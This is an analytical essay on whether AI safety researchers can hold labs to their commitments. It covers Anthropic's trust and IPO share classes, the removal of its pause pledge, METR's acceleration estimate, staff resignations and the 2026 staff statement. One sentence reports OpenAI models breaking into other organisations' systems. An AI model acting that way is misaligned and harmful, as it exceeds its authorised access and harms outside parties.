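A supermajority of stockholders could change Anthropic's trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The lawyers described this arrangement as a failsafe for stockholders and called the whole trust a "modest experiment". They also wrote that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's terms. Safety staff could do so only if they were among those shareholders.

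Outsiders had no good way to judge how strong the failsafe was, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026. The company's certificate of incorporation gives shareholders no power to override the trust, so loops infers that any such power must be in the agreement. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper on Anthropic and OpenAI by Fried, who considers Anthropic's structure the better one but does not think it solves the underlying tension, since a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

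A power to abolish the trust could affect the trustees even if investors never used it. Suppose the trust's directors could stop a launch, costing shareholders $100 billion. If the trustees expected investors to respond by abolishing the trust, they might let the launch go ahead to save their influence for a more dangerous model, and they could reason the same way about the next launch.

### What the share listing changed

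Anthropic filed its plans for a public listing on 26 October 2026 and completed the sale in November at $83 a share. Its *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
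| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share class is the biggest change. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the founders had split their ownership fairly evenly, so none had a large stake. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. That is about 1.4 per cent of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of it, but they cast just over half of the general votes. They could give away nearly all their shares without losing those votes.

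The seven founders vote as a group, and Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how to cast its 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If no majority agrees, the group's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The founders' class disappears once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. With exactly three left, two people could presumably control half of the general vote.

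The listing probably also changed who can end the trust. If that still takes a supermajority of all votes, investors can no longer do it alone, because they have at most 49.9 per cent. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, employees have a formal vote that the founders need if they want to weaken an outside check on themselves, which no safety team in the earlier cases had.

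Safety staff are only a minority of those employees, however. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei without a convincing explanation, most employees might side with him, as OpenAI's did with Altman in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way, but Anthropic's could apparently join the founders in voting against the trust. The employee votes would protect safety staff mainly in a quieter dispute, where the founders wanted to get rid of the trust but most of their colleagues saw no reason to.

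Anthropic warned public investors in the filing that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote. They bought the shares anyway, and Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale. That money is now sunk, so in this case it is the investors who have contributed without getting control.

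Companies that Anthropic still needs have more bargaining power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, almost seven times what the offering raised. Google can't vote its Class N shares, but it has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if certain conditions are met. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to finance some of the payments for it, and bought about $1 billion of stock in November. If the trust's directors wanted a long pause, they would have to consider whether suppliers would wait for their money. Microsoft had similar leverage over OpenAI's board in 2023 without a seat on it.

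### Founders and later employees

Ben Mann's position shows that helping to start a company doesn't guarantee control of it. Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and, according to the filing, is often called a co-founder, but he isn't one of the seven who share the Class F votes. Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Whatever the reason for leaving him out, the seven's power comes from a written voting right, which they can keep even if the company no longer needs their skills.

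A safety researcher hired later has no comparable right. She keeps her vested shares, but she can't use her votes to secure a compute budget or a delay. She depends on the founders' intentions, which may be very good. The founders include Christopher Olah, a pioneer of interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. If they share her goals, they may give her more compute than she could have obtained by bargaining.

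But the founders have money at stake too. At $83 a share, the company is worth about $1.4 trillion and each founder's ordinary shares about $20 billion. A safety decision that cut the share price by 5 per cent would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would reduce the personal loss to about $200 million. Their charities would lose the rest, so even a founder with no interest in getting richer would have a reason to care about the share price.

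KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after most of the founders have left and their special votes have ended, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. The trust will still choose a majority of the directors. Later employees may then depend much more on the trustees, whose special share has no expiry date. The filing also allows for the trust to lose that share one day, to "preserve long-term flexibility".

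### The promise to pause

Anthropic's second assurance was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Higher levels, for models with more dangerous abilities, required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safeguards.

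Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm until the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. The promise was incomplete because Anthropic would decide what counted as acceptable, but it did specify what should happen if the safeguards weren't ready.

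On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the company's commitment to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed the change and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. If one lab pauses alone, less careful rivals may take the lead.

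Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old promise with a roadmap for the company's safety work, regular risk reports and rules for having outsiders review those reports. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself, and an appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic (2026) said one aim was to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making".

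In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some told him that labs' safety promises were not "worth the paper that they were never printed on". He also asked why any other lab should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The strongest complaint came from an outside critic, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it couldn't give in later. An employee who defended the new version conceded that people could easily have got that impression. If employees believed it themselves, some had probably joined or stayed because of it, and they couldn't get back the years they had already worked when the policy changed.

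It is still hard to show that this was a hold-up. Anthropic never offered its staff the pause in return for particular work, and it announced the change openly. It faced real pressure from competitors, and safety researchers disagree about whether one company pausing alone would help. Anthropic also kept some expensive commitments, even when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its models. If the founders had simply been benefiting from a good reputation before dropping the policies behind it, they would probably have given in to that demand too.

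### Can a lab bind itself with a policy it can rewrite?

The strength of a commitment device depends on the least damaging way out of it. Suppose a lab would lose 60 units when people found out it had secretly violated a pause pledge, but only 20 if it rewrote the pledge beforehand. The lab will pause if it would lose less than 20 by doing so. If it would lose more, it will rewrite the pledge, and the penalty of 60 for a secret violation does not affect its choice.

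Laws against breaking published promises can even encourage labs to rewrite them. Under California's law, a lab that expects to miss a target in its safety framework has a good reason to amend the framework first.

Rewriting the policy in February 2026 did bring Anthropic bad publicity and probably reduced trust in the company. Before that, the policy may have influenced many smaller decisions, such as how much to spend on security before a launch. It was a weak commitment device, which is better than none when the temptation to break the commitment is modest. But a pause is most expensive in the circumstances the policy was meant for, because a model capable enough to be dangerous is usually also worth a lot to customers. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a long delay would have put far more money at risk than in 2023.

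Older versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, but did not give the trust a veto. A stronger policy could have let Anthropic tighten its promises at any time while requiring the trust's consent to loosen them, or imposed a year's delay before a weaker version took effect. Either rule would have made mistakes harder to fix, which is a serious drawback when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had followed by 8 July. Frequent revision can be a sign that a company is learning, but a researcher deciding whether to rely on a particular sentence in the policy would still have reason to ask how long it was likely to last.

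### METR and the threshold for AI-accelerated progress

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches it if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and found that Anthropic had understated how much progress was accelerating.

METR published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

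On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had estimated an acceleration that was already under way, so the two still seemed to disagree about the present.

This episode is fairly good evidence for the new approach. Outsiders with access to Anthropic's data criticised its report, and within days the company publicly accepted that the threshold applied. The old policy relied much more on Anthropic to judge itself. METR may not have caused the change, since Anthropic could already have been preparing the statement, but employees who thought the August report too reassuring now had an independent estimate to cite.

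Anthropic still controlled what the public could check. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but the redaction also suits the company commercially. Since February, the policy has not obliged Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fall behind, so an outside evaluator who shows that the company is approaching a danger can't make it slow down.

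It may matter that Anthropic made the statement in a filing for a public share sale. Investors can sue over important false statements in such a filing, so they may now be able to hold Anthropic accountable for what it tells them about AI risk. A safety researcher who knows that such a statement is false may also have better legal protection than one who knows only that a model is dangerous.

### Sharma, Coxon and the company's reply

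*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and inside the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he wanted to spend time on writing and poetry.

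Sharma left about two weeks before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, but his letter did not link his departure to that decision, and he did not accuse the company of breaking a specific agreement. His remark about values fits the idea that commercial pressure gradually weakens good intentions, but it is too general to be evidence of a hold-up.

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, not on safety. On 8 September he announced his resignation after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused them of racing towards AI that could improve itself and said the labs were gambling with people's lives. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the announcement within days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received.

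Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. He told Axios that he was worried about safety and competitive pressure. He would have been richer if he had waited until November, so readers had less reason to suspect that he was acting for money. By resigning, he also gave up whatever leverage he had as an employee, though as one pretraining researcher among many he may not have had much.

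Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction this decade at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

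These replies count in Anthropic's favour in one respect, because a senior safety researcher could say publicly that his employer had no plan for the danger he worked on and keep his job. Under OpenAI's exit terms before 2024, people could have lost their shares for saying less after they had left. But a company that openly agrees with its critics can also be hard to pressure. Coxon had no hidden fact to reveal, and the disagreement was about whether building fast is acceptable when everyone involved admits it is dangerous.

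Anthropic did make one concession that month by promising outside evaluators employee-level access. It is unclear whether Coxon's posts influenced that decision. His colleagues had also begun to press for changes that no lab could make alone.

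## The 2026 staff statement on pacing AI, and the automation of research

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, 1,134 employees of AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

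### Who signed and who objected

The statement had 1,386 signatories by 18 September, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by company from the first evening, with 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. That was roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn figures for the size of each workforce. The share among researchers was probably higher, since these workforces also include salespeople and lawyers.

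Many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and research chief Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Leike and Schulman, who had each led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

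The organisers listed signatories' names and job titles, which would help colleagues spot an impostor, but they do not seem to have explained how they verified signatures. They did know who was behind at least one pseudonym. An OpenAI employee known online as roon reported signing under a real name, which the organisers then replaced with the pseudonym.

The main complaints, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, were that the signatories wanted rules that would protect their own companies, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were more afraid of a few companies controlling AI than of its abilities spreading too fast, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement far too mild for a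 technology that might kill everyone.

### What followed

Nine days after the statement, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) opened by citing it and made 23 policy recommendations. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every lab, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk responded favourably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

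On 29 September six companies, including xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves the companies to enforce it themselves.

In November, Pachocki made the proposal most relevant to safety staff. He suggested that labs adopt common limits on model capability, and that each lab promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. One of his measures was pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but noted that loss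 does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still build a much more capable model.

A lab that kept such a promise would need its safety researchers to succeed before it could build its next model. This would restore some of the leverage that Anthropic's safety staff lost when the company dropped its commitment to pause. The promise would have the same weakness as that commitment, because a lab can usually change a limit it sets for itself.

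None of these steps clearly resulted from the statement. Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause in June, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the statement appeared. The signatories may still have made it easier for officials to act. One reader of Mowshowitz's article, who sometimes talks to policymakers, wrote that public signals like this give officials cover.

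### Why acting together changes the bargain

Suppose ten safety researchers together do work worth 100 to a lab, and each could earn 4 elsewhere. If they all left, the lab would get nothing. If only one left, the other nine would cover for her and the lab would lose just 6. Under the bargaining rule in the worked model, a researcher who negotiates alone gets 4 plus half the surplus of 2, or 5, so ten separate negotiations bring in 50 in total. If the ten negotiate together, they get 40 plus half the surplus of 60, or 70. They get more together because only a group can threaten the later departures, which would hurt the lab much more than the first.

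However, solidarity within a safety team can't restore the bargaining power it loses by delivering its work. The team in the worked model acted together from the start, and its share still fell from 70 to 15. To do better, it would need allies whose future work the lab can't do without, such as the engineers who train the lab's models. OpenAI's staff had that kind of bargaining power in 2023, when almost all of them threatened to leave.

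Making the same demand of every lab also helps because managers can agree to it sincerely. Suppose two labs each get 5 if both race and 8 if both slow down, but a lab that slows down alone gets 0 while its rival gets 10. If both are racing, a lab that slows down alone loses 5, whereas each lab gains 3 if they both slow down.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out. Each lab could still gain 2 by secretly breaking the agreement. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), this is why the labs want neutral, government-backed checks that apply to everyone at the same time. Governments may also have to permit the agreement itself. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle.

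Staff also need to know what people at other labs would do. In February, Google and OpenAI employees had asked their companies to support Anthropic against the Pentagon. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. Schulman said he signed the July statement partly because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. But signing a mild request doesn't show whether someone would resign over it.

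### The statement as evidence of leverage

The statement is weak evidence that staff can make their employers do something they don't want to do. Nobody threatened to strike or quit, and many of the people who could have resisted it had signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Another reader of Mowshowitz's article argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, whereas this one was meant to change government policy. AI researchers have much less leverage over the government than over their employers.

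Executives can also support coordination in public while overruling their own staff. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day the companies signed the White House accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

Three of Meta's senior AI staff signed, including its director of alignment. Their signatures are somewhat better evidence of independence, because Zuckerberg's public position was so different. Even at Meta, signing didn't require staff to openly risk their jobs or require the company to change anything.

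Recruitment gives a clearer sign of leverage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a reason to present Anthropic as a good influence, but his account fits the theory well. A candidate with several offers hasn't handed over any work yet, and the lab she rejects can still change its behaviour to attract the next one.

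### Will researchers stay scarce?

In the Brookings essay, a venture capitalist expected researchers' power to grow along with the technology. Doctorates take years, so labs can't quickly train replacements, and researchers who dislike their employer can leave to start a competitor. The essay's best evidence is that staff had already won concessions, including Altman's return. It proposes that employees elect a representative to the board or form a works council, an elected body that advises management. Either would let employees use their temporary scarcity to secure a lasting right, much as Anthropic's founders did with their special votes.

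Mowshowitz predicted the opposite in July 2026, writing that employees at AI labs would probably lose their leverage over time and should organise while they still had it. People who share this view argue that a threat to leave matters only if leaving would create a problem the lab can't otherwise solve. As AI does more of the research, the lab has more ways to solve such problems.

Pay could help settle the disagreement, but the Brookings figure of $5 million or more a year for star researchers doesn't separate those who make models safer from those who make them more capable. A safety researcher may be well paid only because another team would hire her to build models. It would be more useful to compare what labs offer people with similar experience for the two kinds of work, and to see how long safety vacancies stay open. If safety staff were becoming scarcer, their pay should rise relative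 to their colleagues' pay.

### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months before | 76%, May 2026 |
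| How much faster Claude could make a small training program run | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| How often Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher took | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

The last measure makes Claude look better than it is, because Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Writing code is also only part of the job. Anthropic later estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

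Outsiders have questioned how these numbers translate into faster progress. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI. Anthropic thought this was somewhat too high, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the boost it was seeing. Redwood Research disagrees in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough.

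AI is also doing safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a question OpenAI's superintelligence team had studied in 2023. The agents tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own results and those of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules. Still, designing and running such experiments is a large part of many safety researchers' work.

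The labs expect to go much further. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Hassabis said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Anthropic is less definite. It has written that an AI able to design its own successor isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The trends at Anthropic make these forecasts hard to dismiss, even though companies that need investors have a reason to make bold ones.

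### Automation and human judgement

Automation could greatly reduce the ten researchers' bargaining power or greatly increase it, depending on whether the lab still needs them.

| Situation | Value with the team | Lab's fallback | Team's fallback | Team gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 100 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| AI can do half of the team's work without it | 100 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Rival labs have the same AI, so outside offers fall by half | 100 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
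| AI triples the value of the work but still needs the team's judgement | 300 | 0 | 40 | 170 |

If the lab expects AI to replace the team before the next project, breaking a promise now also puts less future cooperation at risk.

Some evidence supports the optimistic case. Anthropic reports that people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck. Suppose review takes 20 per cent of the time on a project and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 28 per cent as long as before, and review accounts for 71 per cent of that time. An extra reviewer is then worth much more to the lab than an extra programmer.

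Safety judgement may also be harder to automate than code review. A lab that isn't sure whether its models are honest has a good reason not to let them approve their successors. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, which suggests that the lab still needs people who can weigh it.

However, a bottleneck gives people leverage only if the lab chooses to keep it. Managers could accept less review, especially if a rival already has, or they could automate it. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A lab may also need only two or three people with excellent judgement, and the rest of the team would then lose its leverage even if those few became extremely valuable. Junior researchers might then find it hard to get the experience they need to develop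 good judgement.

Listing a lab's shares adds another pressure, because investors may object if managers use scarce compute for safety research when customers would pay for it. Altman seems to have seen a conflict, since he cited safety when he delayed OpenAI's listing. But a listing could also make a mass resignation more expensive for the lab, because investors would react within minutes. Anthropic went public only in November, and Amodei called that month for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, so the listing hasn't yet stopped him from speaking out.

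Amodei also wants the law to require testing, audits and embedded evaluators. If Congress passed such a law, labs would have to pay for human judgement even when they would rather not. Safety researchers would also have more employers to choose from. A researcher who could move to an independent evaluator would have a better outside option than one who could only move to another lab using the same AI.
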